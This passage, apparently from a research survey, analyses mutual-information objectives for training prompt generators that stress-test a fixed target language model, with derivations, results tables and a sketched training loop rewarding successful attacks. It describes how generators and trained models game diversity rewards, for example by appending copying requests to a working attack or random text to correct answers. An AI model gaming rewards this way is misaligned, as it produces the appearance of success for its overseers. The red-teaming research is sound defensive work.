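Chen and colleagues used six words, picked in advance, to tell their generator which style to use. A latent code, such as a number from 1 to 5, removes the need to pick these words. The code has no meaning at first, and the trainer rewards outputs from which an observer can recover it. Getting this reward requires the model to behave differently under each code, so the codes acquire meanings during training. Afterwards, the user samples one output per code to get a diverse set.

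### Codes for agents without a goal

The method comes from research on agents that explore with no task to complete. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, give an agent a code $z$ and let it act until it stops in some state $s$. A second network, the discriminator, guesses the code from that state. Leaving out the starting state, the agent's reward is

$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

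The average of this reward is the Barber–Agakov bound on the mutual information between the code and the final state. With 30 equally likely codes, the reward is almost $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ nats when the discriminator is right and confident, and zero when the discriminator does no better than chance.

In a small grid world where a random push followed one in every five steps, the agent learned to walk to a different area for each of the 30 codes. Larger problems were harder because the reward is noisy and keeps changing as the discriminator learns. With neural networks, the method failed until Gregor and colleagues held the reward fixed while the agent trained, and the agent fixed while the discriminator trained. The method also explores weakly because the discriminator can't recognise states the agent has never visited.

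Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm has no codes, and its second network infers the agent's actions from the agent's final observation. In one test, the agent saw images of two handwritten digits. It could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting was random. The agent controlled 100 combinations of digits, out of 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, and its estimated empowerment reached 4.6 nats, or 99.5 distinguishable states. The random handwriting added nothing to the score, and a tester likewise wants random variation in a target's wording to add nothing.

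*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to simulated robots, which learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward. Its method, DIAYN, always draws the codes with equal probability. Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm can instead learn which codes to draw, but it then favours those that already receive the most reward, so the others get no training. On a simulated running robot, the effective number of codes soon fell to a handful. Generators trained only for success repeat their prompts for much the same reason.

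DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as possible under each code. With $A$ for the agent's actions, the full objective is

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The last term pushes the skills further apart. An agent that moves randomly under one code has to stay well away from the states it visits under the others, or the discriminator will confuse the codes. But Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different.

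Their discriminator takes states as input, not actions, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. If a robot arm grips a cup and the cup stays still, an observer can't tell how hard the arm is gripping. In test generation, the prompt is the action and the target's response is the state.

### UpSkill's reward for each token

*UpSkill*, by Shah, Yang and colleagues, applies latent codes to a language model that solves mathematics problems. The code is a short prefix, such as "Strategy 3", placed before the question. The question is the context $c$ because it stays fixed while the code varies. The objective is $I(Z;Y \mid C)$, where $Y$ is the trained model's own response.

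This method needs no discriminator, because the language model can compute how probable a response is under every code. For each token, the reward compares its probability under the code in use with its average probability over all $N$ codes:

$$r(y;z) = \sum_t \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid c, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid c, z', y_{<t})}$$

Shah and colleagues use it within group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to one input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each step picks a question and a code at random, samples a group of responses, and scores each one by

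$$R(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \alpha\, r(y;z) - \beta\,\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}(y)$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty, which the main mathematics experiments left out.

### Why the reward overstates the information

Shah and colleagues treat the average of $r$ as an estimate of the mutual information, but its expected value is larger. To see why, fix the question and drop it from the notation. Multiplying the denominators over all the tokens gives

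$$m(y) = \prod_t \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid z', y_{<t})$$

Each factor is a probability distribution over the next token, so $m$ is a valid distribution over whole responses. It describes a writer who picks a new random code for every token. The real model picks one code and keeps it, which gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} \prod_t p(y_t \mid z', y_{<t}) = \prod_t \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid y_{<t})\, p(y_t \mid z', y_{<t})$$

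The two distributions differ only in how they weight the codes. The true marginal $p$ gives more weight to codes that fit the text so far, while $m$ weights them all equally from beginning to end. Splitting the logarithm gives the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{m(y)}\right] = I(Z;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m)$$

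The expected reward is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information.

The gap can be large. Suppose there are two codes and two possible tokens, "a" and "b". Each token is "a" with probability 0.9 under code 1 and 0.1 under code 2, independently of earlier tokens.

| Response length | Expected reward (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 tokens | 0.74 | 0.51 |
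| 10 tokens | 3.68 | 0.69 |

With two codes, the mutual information levels off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the reward grows in proportion to length because it counts the same evidence again at every token. If one code makes the model answer in Spanish, a reader can identify the code after a word or two, but every later Spanish word still adds to the reward. With $N$ codes, each token can add up to $\ln N$, so a 300-token response with five codes could score as much as 483, although the mutual information is at most 1.61 nats.

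Shah and colleagues' training logs partly fit this account. In two runs with five codes, the logged information reward averaged 8.05 over the last 100 steps, far above 1.61. But in some other runs the average was negative, as low as −4.26. The expected reward can't be negative if the model samples its responses from the distribution used to score them, so the logged number is not exactly the expected reward.

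The same token probabilities also give the correct reward. For each code, sum the log-probabilities over the whole response, and only then average the resulting probabilities over codes:

$$r^*(y;z) = \ln p(y \mid z) - \ln \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y \mid z')$$

The average of $r^*$ is exactly the mutual information, because the model receives only the $N$ codes. Like the contrastive bound, this average saturates, in this case at $\ln N$. The per-token version does not saturate, so it may be more useful for training, even though it is a poor measure of mutual information.

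### From information to repeated attempts

Shah and colleagues want different strategies because users often let a model try a problem several times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Their lemma relates the improvement in pass@k to the mutual information between code and response, under two assumptions:

1. Averaged over the $k$ codes, the trained model's distribution of responses is the same as the base model's. The codes only divide up what the base model already did.
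2. A code that changes the distribution of responses also changes the success rate. If $a$ is the base model's success rate and $a_z$ the rate under code $z$, then $|a_z - a| \ge \eta\,\delta_z$ for some constant $\eta > 0$. Here $\delta_z$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses.

Let $G$ be the fraction of the base model's remaining failures, after $k$ attempts, that the codes eliminate. The lemma says that

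$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\eta^2 I^2}{2\varphi(k)^2}\right) \le G \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{kI}{4(1-u)^2}\right), \qquad \varphi(k) = \frac{k\ln k}{k-1}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information for the question and $u$ is the success rate of the best code.

Suppose the base model solves a problem half the time, so two attempts succeed at least once with probability 75%. If its behaviour is instead split between one code that always succeeds and one that never does, the average success rate is still 50%, but trying both codes succeeds every time. The first assumption keeps the average of the $a_z$ at $a$, and the chance that every attempt fails, $\prod_z (1-a_z)$, is smaller the more the $a_z$ differ. The second assumption guarantees that they differ. The first assumption also prevents any code from making a response more than $k$ times as likely as it was under the base model, and the proof uses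 this bound to convert mutual information into a minimum total variation distance.

The lemma's guarantee depends heavily on $\eta$. With five codes that a reader can identify perfectly, $I = \ln 5$ and the lower bound is $1 - e^{-1.6\eta^2}$, which is only 1.6% of the remaining failures when $\eta = 0.1$. The upper bound is also loose when one of the codes does well. If the best of five codes succeeds 90% of the time, the upper bound allows half the failures to disappear when $I$ is just 0.006 nats.

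The second assumption is also doubtful for text. If one code produces a solution in English and another produces the same solution in Spanish, their outputs can have a total variation distance of 1 and identical success rates, which forces $\eta$ to zero. Some codes in one of Shah and colleagues' Qwen models did produce answers in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax. Finally, the lemma concerns the true mutual information, but training raises an upper bound on it, so the reward can rise without strengthening the lemma's guarantee.

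### Results on arithmetic and word problems

The clearest demonstration used a tiny transformer that received three digits and had to combine two of them with an arithmetic operator to make the third. When trained only for correctness, it succeeded 79.3% of the time whether it had one attempt or five. With the information reward, the codes specialised in different operators. Single attempts then succeeded only 39.0% of the time, but at least one of five succeeded 89.7% of the time. A tester might accept a worse average attempt in exchange for a better set of attempts.

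For language models, Shah and colleagues used 2,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K for training and 500 for testing. The table gives the share of test problems solved at least once in five attempts, averaged over the runs they counted as successful.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.0% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
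| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.4% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

Qwen 2.5-7B gained 3.4 percentage points on average. The small distilled model, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, became much worse. Shah and colleagues suspect that its size and heavy earlier training made it more fragile. In failed runs, it often repeated one word or phrase endlessly.

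The averages leave out runs that collapsed or showed no rise in the information reward. Shah and colleagues tried four settings with the information reward for each model, but the results include three for Qwen and only one for each of the other two models. The one Llama run included had an average information reward of −0.57 at the end of training, so its gain is hard to credit to mutual information.

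Qwen's results don't fit the lemma's explanation very well either. Its single-attempt accuracy averaged 63.8% with the information reward and 56.7% without it, a difference of 7.1 points. Under the lemma's first assumption, single-attempt accuracy would stay where it was before training, and all of the benefit would come from differences between codes. But single-attempt accuracy improved by more than five-attempt accuracy did. The run with the highest five-attempt accuracy, 93.0%, had a logged information reward of only 0.43, while the two runs with a logged reward of 8.05 reached 91.2% and 91.6%. With 500 problems, these differences are close to sampling error. The reward may have helped partly by keeping training varied, or the prefix itself may have mattered, since the comparison models saw only the question.

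Some codes worked badly. One Llama model solved 54.6% of problems with a code that produced chaotic, self-referential answers, against 72% to 79% with the others. Runs that failed altogether had often produced separate kinds of gibberish, which are very easy to tell apart. Raising the number of codes from 5 to 10 or 20 did not improve pass@k, which Shah and colleagues attribute to school problems having only one or two broad solution methods.

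Differences between tokens often reflect formatting or paraphrase. Measuring the mutual information between the code and an embedding of the whole response is closer to what a tester wants, but in experiments it frequently made training unstable. *Structured Response Diversity with Mutual Information*, an earlier version of the work, reports the same instability.

### Preferring the response to the right prompt

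Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, use preference pairs instead of a reward. In their method, mutual information preference optimisation (MIPO), the model writes one response to each prompt and another to a different prompt chosen at random. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first response for the original prompt. If the original prompt asks for a soup recipe and the random one asks about taxes, the recipe is preferred and the tax advice is rejected.

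DPO scores a response by how much likelier it has become than under a frozen reference model:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(x,y^+)}}{e^{s(x,y^+)} + e^{s(x,y^-)}}$$

This is the contrastive objective with two candidate responses. A response to a randomly chosen prompt is an exact sample from $p(y)$, so the method doesn't have to calculate $p(y)$, which would take too much computation. Subtracting the average loss from $\ln 2$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between prompts and the reference model's responses. *InfoPO* (2025) derives a similar connection for ordinary preference data, then replaces the contrastive bound with the NWJ bound.

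As in the row half of SAMI's objective, the best score is the pointwise mutual information, here $\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Setting it equal to $s(x,y)$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the ideal trained model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

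Suppose two replies to a prompt are equally likely before training. One would suit almost any prompt, so its pointwise mutual information with this prompt is about zero. The other's is 3 nats. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained model makes the specific reply $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as the generic one.

Both terms in the brackets come from the reference model, which never changes, so MIPO makes the model favour responses that had high pointwise mutual information before training. Nam and colleagues point out that maximising the mutual information of the model as it changes would require new responses and rewards throughout training.

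The conditional version is for personalisation, so the user's query stays fixed while information about the user varies. For example, a request to explain random variables should get different answers for someone with a mathematics PhD and someone in seventh grade. The model generates the preferred response given the user's details, and the rejected response given either another user's details or none. Leaving the details out generally worked better.

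Leaving them out also changes what the method measures. The model's distribution of responses to a bare query, $q$, is not the average of its response distributions across all kinds of user. The learned log-ratio therefore has an expected value equal to the conditional mutual information plus the KL divergence of the true average from $q$, so, like UpSkill's reward, it exceeds the mutual information.

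Nam and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On personalisation, they report gains of 3–16% over prompting the model with the same user details, with a 51% increase for Qwen 2.5-1.5B. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where they used the unconditional version of MIPO, the gains were 1–20%. The first version of their paper compares several ways of training, and the table averages its win rates over three personalisation datasets. A larger model judged the responses, and ties counted as wins.

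| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, user details in the prompt | 76.6% | 69.0% |
| Supervised, on the preferred responses | 77.5% | 69.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, information reward | 78.6% | 68.6% |
| Contrastive bound, two users per query | 87.4% | 71.1% |
| MIPO | 89.3% | 71.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, information reward and AI judge | 77.7% | 76.3% |

Supervised training on the same preferred responses hardly helped the small Llama model, while both contrastive methods helped it a great deal. This comparison, which Chen and colleagues' ablation lacked, suggests that the contrast itself can matter. The contrastive gains were small on the larger Qwen model, which Nam and colleagues trained only once per method. The best result came from adding a judge that scored how well each response suited the user.

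MIPO also reduced the overlap in wording between responses in 11 of 15 model-dataset combinations, while supervised training increased it in 11. Nam and colleagues suspect that the reduction comes from dividing by $\pi(y)$, which penalises responses that are common across prompts.

### Training a prompt generator against a fixed target

Shah et al. and Nam et al. both train the model that responds. A tester has to leave that model unchanged and train the generator instead. The adaptation below uses the same parts but is not a published result.

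The code now goes to the generator, which writes a prompt $x_z$ for each code $z$ in a fixed context, and the target responds with $y_z$. Applying UpSkill's formula to the generator's own tokens would only make the code recognisable in the prompt, and so would preferring prompts written for the right code over prompts written for a random one. The reward has to use the target's likelihoods:

$$r_z = \ln\frac{p(y_z \mid x_z)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_z \mid x_{z'})}$$

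The reward $r_z$ is one term of the contrastive bound, with one prompt per code as the batch. The earlier derivation still works because it requires only that a prompt picked at random from the batch follows the generator's overall distribution, which is true when the codes are equally common. The average of $r_z$ is therefore a lower bound on $I(X;Y \mid C)$. Averaging $r_z$ over many responses to one prompt $x$ also gives an approximation of $d(x)$, which determines which prompts the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm makes more frequent.

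The training loop resembles the template in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), which cycles through sampling with a code, updating the policy by reinforcement learning and updating a decoder. The decoder is unnecessary when the target's likelihoods are available.

```
repeat
    choose a context c
    for each code z from 1 to N
        x[z] = prompt sampled from generator(c, z)
        y[z] = response sampled from target(x[z])

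    for each code z
        for each code j
            L[j] = log-likelihood of y[z] given x[j], under the target
        r[z] = L[z] - logsumexp(L) + ln N
        R[z] = success(y[z]) + alpha * r[z] - beta * KL penalty for x[z]

    update the generator by reinforcement learning, with rewards R
```

The target's weights never change, and no gradient passes through it. Each $R$ is a number attached to a prompt. The success term replaces UpSkill's correctness term, since mutual information alone does not reward the generator for finding failures.

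Suppose there are four codes, and one response has a log-likelihood of −50 under its own prompt and −52, −55 and −60 under the other three. Its reward is

$$\ln 4 - \ln\left(1 + e^{-2} + e^{-5} + e^{-10}\right) \approx 1.39 - 0.13 = 1.25$$

If the second prompt were a paraphrase that made the response just as likely, its log-probability would rise from −52 to −50 and the reward would fall to 0.69. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a successful attack would then score 1.34 instead of 1.63, before the KL penalty. A distinctive prompt that failed would score 0.63, so success matters more than variety in this example. UpSkill's per-token average would remove the upper limit of $\ln 4$ but would also favour prompts that produce long responses.

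If the target returns only text, the tester can train a classifier $q(z \mid y, c)$ to guess the code from the response, and use

$$r_z = \ln q(z \mid y_z, c) + \ln N$$

With four codes and a classifier that gives the right one a probability of 70%, the reward is $\ln 0.7 + \ln 4 \approx 1.03$. Its average is a lower bound on $I(Z;Y \mid C)$, and therefore also on $I(X;Y \mid C)$. Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm suggests a version without codes, in which a language model guesses the prompt token by token from the response:

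$$r = \sum_t \big[\ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y, c) - \ln \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator. This sum is a single sample of the Barber–Agakov bound, written out token by token. It allows more distinct prompts than there are codes.

The generator can become repetitive within each code. The classifier's reward is highest when each code leads to a predictable kind of response, and the likelihood-based reward never compares two prompts written for the same code. The tester could end up with exactly $N$ useful prompts, one for each code. One remedy is to add more codes, though this did not help Shah and colleagues with their mathematics problems. Another is to use DIAYN's last term to reward the generator for varying its prompts within a code, as long as the responses remain recognisable.

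A preference-based version needs no reinforcement learning. For one context and code, the generator writes two prompts, and the tester sends both to the target. The tester computes both rewards against the same set of prompts from the other codes, and DPO trains the generator to prefer the prompt with the higher reward. In the example above, that would favour the prompt that earned 1.25 over one that earned 0.69. DPO uses only the ranking, so a difference of 0.01 would count as much as a difference of 1 unless the tester discarded near-ties. The target's responses are also random, so using a single response to each prompt could easily misrank a close pair.

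## What a high estimate shows about a set of prompts

Even if the estimate is accurate, high mutual information means only that the responses differ from prompt to prompt in some recognisable way. A tester wants the prompts to bring out different behaviours, preferably different failures. Some sets of prompts score very highly without doing this, and some that do it score close to zero.

### Repeated strings and changes of format

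Suppose the generator asks the target to repeat eight random lower-case letters, which allows $26^8$ prompts, about 209 billion. If the target copies the letters correctly, every response identifies its prompt, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the prompts, $8\ln 26 \approx 26$ nats. A thousand prompts that each drew a different behaviour could score at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, less than the 9.8 nats from copying three random letters. As with the 40-digit numbers earlier, the tester learns only that the target can copy text.

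This follows from the definition. Cukier derives that conditional mutual information is highest when one variable is a one-to-one function of the other, and copying is the simplest such function. A contrastive estimate would be capped at $\ln K$, but the copying prompts would still receive the highest reward available.

Adding a reward for successful attacks does not solve this, because the generator can attach a copying request to an attack that already works. If it made a hundred versions of one attack by adding instructions of the form "finish with the word *lantern*", each with a different word, it would receive the full success reward every time and another 4.6 nats for variety.

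*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports similar behavior in a model trained to answer grade-school mathematics questions. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a diversity term, which was not mutual information. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. Multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between question and response did not prevent this, because the model switched to random text loosely related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model graded the whole response.

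Changes of language and format also score well. A generator could write one request in ten languages and ask for each answer in five formats. If the target uses the prompt's language and the requested format even when it refuses, the 50 combinations score $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ nats, though the target might refuse all 50 at the same rate. The same problem occurs with simulated agents. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) notes that neural networks easily detect minor numerical differences, so agents trained to maximise mutual information often learn skills that barely differ.

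Changing a prompt's language can expose a serious weakness, as when a target refuses a request in English but complies in Welsh. But the full-text score is the same whether or not the target treats the two languages differently.

### Rare failures and open-ended answers

Now take two prompts, sent equally often, that draw the same responses except that one of them causes a failure 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.5%. Writing $h(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$,

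$$I(X;Y) = h(0.005) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(0.01) \approx 0.0315 - 0.0280 = 0.0035 \text{ nats}$$

This value is half a percent of the maximum for two prompts. Sending the prompts in the best possible proportions raises it only to 0.0037. Yet if users sent the second prompt a million times, the target would fail about 10,000 times.

A trivial difference in style can easily raise the estimate. If two prompts are equally likely, and the target begins its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time after one and 50% of the time after the other, that difference alone adds 0.0051 nats to the mutual information between prompt and response.

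Rare failures add little mutual information even when there are many prompts. Suppose a hundred prompts each cause their own distinct kind of failure 1% of the time and otherwise draw the same responses. A failure then identifies its prompt, but the other 99% of responses carry no information about which prompt was used, so the mutual information is $0.01 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.046$ nats. A hundred prompts that each ask the target to repeat a different word score a hundred times as much.

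Such small values are also hard to measure. A hundred responses to the prompt with the 1% failure rate will include no failures 37% of the time. Even a tester who knew both failure rates exactly and averaged the log-ratios over sampled pairs would need about 800 pairs to reduce the standard error to half of the 0.0035 nats.

Open-ended prompts are at a disadvantage for a different reason. The objective subtracts the uncertainty about the output that remains once the prompt is known. Suppose ten prompts each ask for a story about a particular animal, and an eleventh asks for a story about any animal. The tester records which animal appears, and for the eleventh prompt the target chooses evenly among the same ten. The ten specific prompts alone score $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. Adding the eleventh with equal probability lowers the score to 2.1 nats, so the highest-scoring distribution leaves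 it out, even though it is the only prompt that shows which animal the target chooses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The disadvantage comes from overlap between answers. Two open-ended prompts whose answers never overlap, such as the requests for a bird and a dessert, still score $\ln 2$. But when the tester sorts responses into a limited number of categories, fewer open-ended prompts can avoid overlapping. With 100 categories, the score can reach 4.6 nats if each prompt leads to a single category, but at most 2.3 if each prompt spreads its responses evenly over ten.

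### How far apart the responses are

Mutual information depends on whether responses can be told apart, not on how different they are. If one of two equally likely prompts always draws "Yes." and the other always draws "Yes!", the prompt and response share $\ln 2$ nats, the same as if one drew a polite refusal and the other a dangerous set of instructions. Ozair and colleagues point out that invertible transformations of the data don't change the value, so every response could be replaced with another, however harmless or harmful, without changing the number, as long as different responses stayed different. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) gives this as the reason simulated robots trained on mutual information often learn simple, static behaviours.

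Ozair and colleagues propose a replacement, the Wasserstein dependency measure. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ and the product $p(x)p(y)$, which describes prompts and responses paired at random. The new measure uses the Wasserstein distance between the same two distributions. This is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels:

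$$I_W(X;Y) = \mathcal{W}\big(p(x,y),\, p(x)p(y)\big) = \sup_{f}\,\big(\bar f_{\text{true}} - \bar f_{\text{random}}\big)$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{true}}$ is a critic's average score for true prompt-response pairs, and $\bar f_{\text{random}}$ is its average score for pairs matched at random. The critic $f$ must be 1-Lipschitz, which means its scores for two pairs cannot differ by more than the distance between those pairs.

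The tester has to supply the distance. If different prompts are placed very far apart, the optimal transport moves no probability from one prompt to another, and the measure becomes the average Wasserstein distance between each prompt's responses and the pool. If the distance between prompts is small, two nearly identical prompts would score low even if their responses were very different, and a tester would probably want to know about such a pair. For responses, a tester might set the distance between "Yes." and "Yes!" at 0.02, and the distance between an ordinary answer and a harmful one at 1.

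| Two prompts, sent equally often | Mutual information | Wasserstein measure |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes." and always "Yes!" | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Always ordinary and always harmful | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Always ordinary and 1% harmful | 0.0035 | 0.005 |

The change of punctuation scores about 200 times as high as the rare failure under mutual information, but only twice as high under the Wasserstein measure. The tester could make the rare failure score higher under the Wasserstein measure by increasing the distance to the harmful answer.

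Ozair and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of images, not on prompts or language models. Each image contained several handwritten characters, and its partner contained the character that follows each one in its alphabet. They trained image encoders with the usual contrastive objective and with a version that penalised the critic for changing too fast, then checked how well a simple classifier could recover the characters. With 50,000 training examples, the usual objective worked almost perfectly for one or two characters. With three characters, there were 137,280 possible combinations, more than the number of training examples, and the usual objective's performance fell sharply.

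The penalised version declined more gradually and did better throughout. On photographs of faces cut in half, it scored 0.87 with both network types tested, compared with 0.85 and 0.82 for the usual objective. These results show that the encoders captured more of what was in the images, but not that a generator trained this way would find more varied behaviour.

Park and colleagues come closer to test generation, since they train an agent to produce different outcomes for different codes. They define the distance between two states as the fewest steps needed to get from one to the other. In five simulated environments, their agent generally reached a wider range of states than agents trained on mutual information, and it was the only one to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images. A method that used Euclidean distance learned to move when it had the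 robot's coordinates, but failed with images, where the distance between pixel values means little.

The choice of distance therefore matters a lot. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) notes that changing the distance in the same objective produces a different method. Researchers still build on the measure, as in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026).

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute that the Wasserstein distance explains METRA's success. In theory the Lipschitz constraint applies to every pair of neighbouring states, but METRA's training procedure enforces it only on average. They show that the resulting objective for learning state representations approximates a contrastive bound on mutual information. When they replaced the objective with that bound in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, performance stayed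 the same. Their own method, which also uses the bound, roughly matched METRA over six tasks.

However, their agent failed to discover skills when they rewarded it with the full bound, and succeeded only after they removed the part that subtracts the scores of other codes. Changing the form of the critic also ruined performance. So mutual information may be a good way to learn a representation of outcomes, but these experiments are evidence against using it alone as the reward.

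Text has no distance measure as natural as the number of steps between two states. Distance between sentence embeddings, the obvious choice, may be small between a refusal and a harmful answer on the same topic but large between refusals on different topics. A tester who used this distance would reward changes of topic.

### Measuring a chosen feature of the response

The most practical remedy is to decide which differences matter before measuring anything. The tester reduces each response to a feature $B$, such as a behaviour label or a cluster of responses with similar meanings, and measures $I(X;B \mid C)$. By the chain rule,

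$$I(X;Y \mid C) = I(X;B \mid C) + I(X;Y \mid B, C)$$

The last term is the information that the feature leaves out, such as wording or language. It cannot be negative, so the information about the feature never exceeds the information about the full response. This is the data-processing inequality again, with a classifier as the further step. The classifier might give each response one of four labels: "refuses", "answers", "copies text" or "fails".

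| Set of prompts | Full text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Copy eight random letters | 26 nats | 0 |
| One request in 50 combinations of language and format, same refusal rate | 3.9 nats | 0 |
| Two prompts refused 90% and 10% of the time | At least 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Two prompts that differ only in a 1% failure rate | 0.0035 nats | 0.0035 nats |

With the label, a set of prompts gets no credit for copying and formatting but keeps full credit for the difference in refusals. The tester also has to state what counts as an effect. For example, a tester who cares whether the target switches language can add a label for that.

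The label removes differences in style that would otherwise score more than a rare failure, but it cannot raise the failure's own score, because the inequality rules that out. The tester can then add a reward for success, or combine the labels with the Wasserstein measure. Four labels have only six pairs, so the tester could set all the distances by hand and place "fails" far from the rest.

The inequality requires that the classifier see only the response and the context. Suppose two prompts ask whether 7 is prime and whether 8 is prime, and the target answers "Yes" to both. The responses are identical, so they share no information with the prompts. A judge who also reads the prompts would mark one answer correct and the other wrong, and these labels would share $\ln 2$ nats with the prompts. This can be a sensible measurement, but it isn't a lower bound on $I(X;Y \mid C)$.

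Labeling responses also changes how the tester estimates the mutual information. The probability of "refuses" is the sum of the probabilities of every possible refusal, so the tester can't get it from the likelihood of a single response. The tester has to send each prompt several times and count how often each label occurs. This is feasible with few labels, and the resulting table of frequencies is small enough for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

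Estimates calculated from label counts are slightly too high, because the counts will differ by chance even between prompts with identical behaviour. For 20 prompts, five labels and 50 responses per prompt, the estimate would average about 0.04 nats even if the true value were zero. Shuffling the labels among the prompts and recalculating shows how large this error is in a given sample.

When the tester can't list the behaviours in advance, they can cluster the responses by meaning and use the clusters as labels. The embedding then determines which responses count as different, and an embedding that separates languages would bring back the problem the labels were meant to solve. For tasks with checkable answers, the tester can do better by classifying responses by solution method. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measures variety this way, counting different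 verified solutions to one problem instead of different texts.

Even that count depended on the wording of the prompt. Removing hints about how to solve the problem raised the average breadth of eight correct answers from GPT-5.4 by 0.79 at one difficulty level and 0.20 at the next. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the increases were 0.87 and 0.86. A tester who compares two models should use the same wording for both.

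### What the quantity has tracked in practice

The best-known success of mutual information with language models already used a feature of this kind. When Sorensen and colleagues chose prompt templates in 2022, they first reduced the model's output to a small set of answers for most of their tasks. They ignored tokens that did not begin a possible answer and added up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", so a template could not score well just by making the model capitalise differently.

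The experiments used eight models, from 124 million to 175 billion parameters, and eight datasets. On the largest model, the template with the highest mutual information was more accurate than the average template on every dataset, and it was the best of the 20 templates on three datasets. Two unlabelled examples were enough to choose a template far better than average. Averaging the answers from the top five templates did at least as well as averaging all 20 on seven of the eight datasets.

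The weak cases were COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Apart from the largest model on COPA, no template did much better than guessing on either task, so the method had few good templates to select. On the largest model, accuracy on both datasets would have dropped sharply without the single highest-scoring template. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not necessarily mean high accuracy.

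They expected the method to work because a high score requires confident answers, and they had reason to think that GPT-3's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. A test generator isn't looking for correct answers, so that reason does not apply to it. Training a generator to maximise the measure also optimises it much more strongly than selecting one of 20 hand-written templates does.

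Song and colleagues measured the empowerment of language model agents and proposed it as a proxy for general capability. They argue that if rewards are spread uniformly over future states, an agent with more influence over those states earns more reward on average. For a tester, the corresponding assumption would be that every distinguishable response is equally likely to matter. The copying example shows how wrong this assumption can be.

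Mutual information can also mislead when it is calculated from what a prompt writer intends instead of what the model does. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a study of models that predict binary sequences, considers a writer who designs each prompt to stand for a different sequence. The mutual information between the prompts and the intended sequences can be high even if the writer ignores everything the predictor has learned. The paper corrects for this by subtracting a KL divergence that measures the mismatch between the writer's intended pairing and the predictor. A tester avoids the problem by calculating mutual information from the target model's real responses.

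A more recent measure separates the variety that comes from the prompts from the variety that comes from the model. It starts from the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct outputs calculated from their similarities. To calculate it, one compares every pair of $n$ outputs, arranges the similarities in a matrix $K_Y$, divides by $n$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These sum to one, so they have an entropy, and the score is

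$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Identical outputs give a score of 1, and $n$ completely dissimilar outputs give $n$. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2026, do the same for the prompts and for prompts and outputs together. In the present notation, they split the entropy as

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

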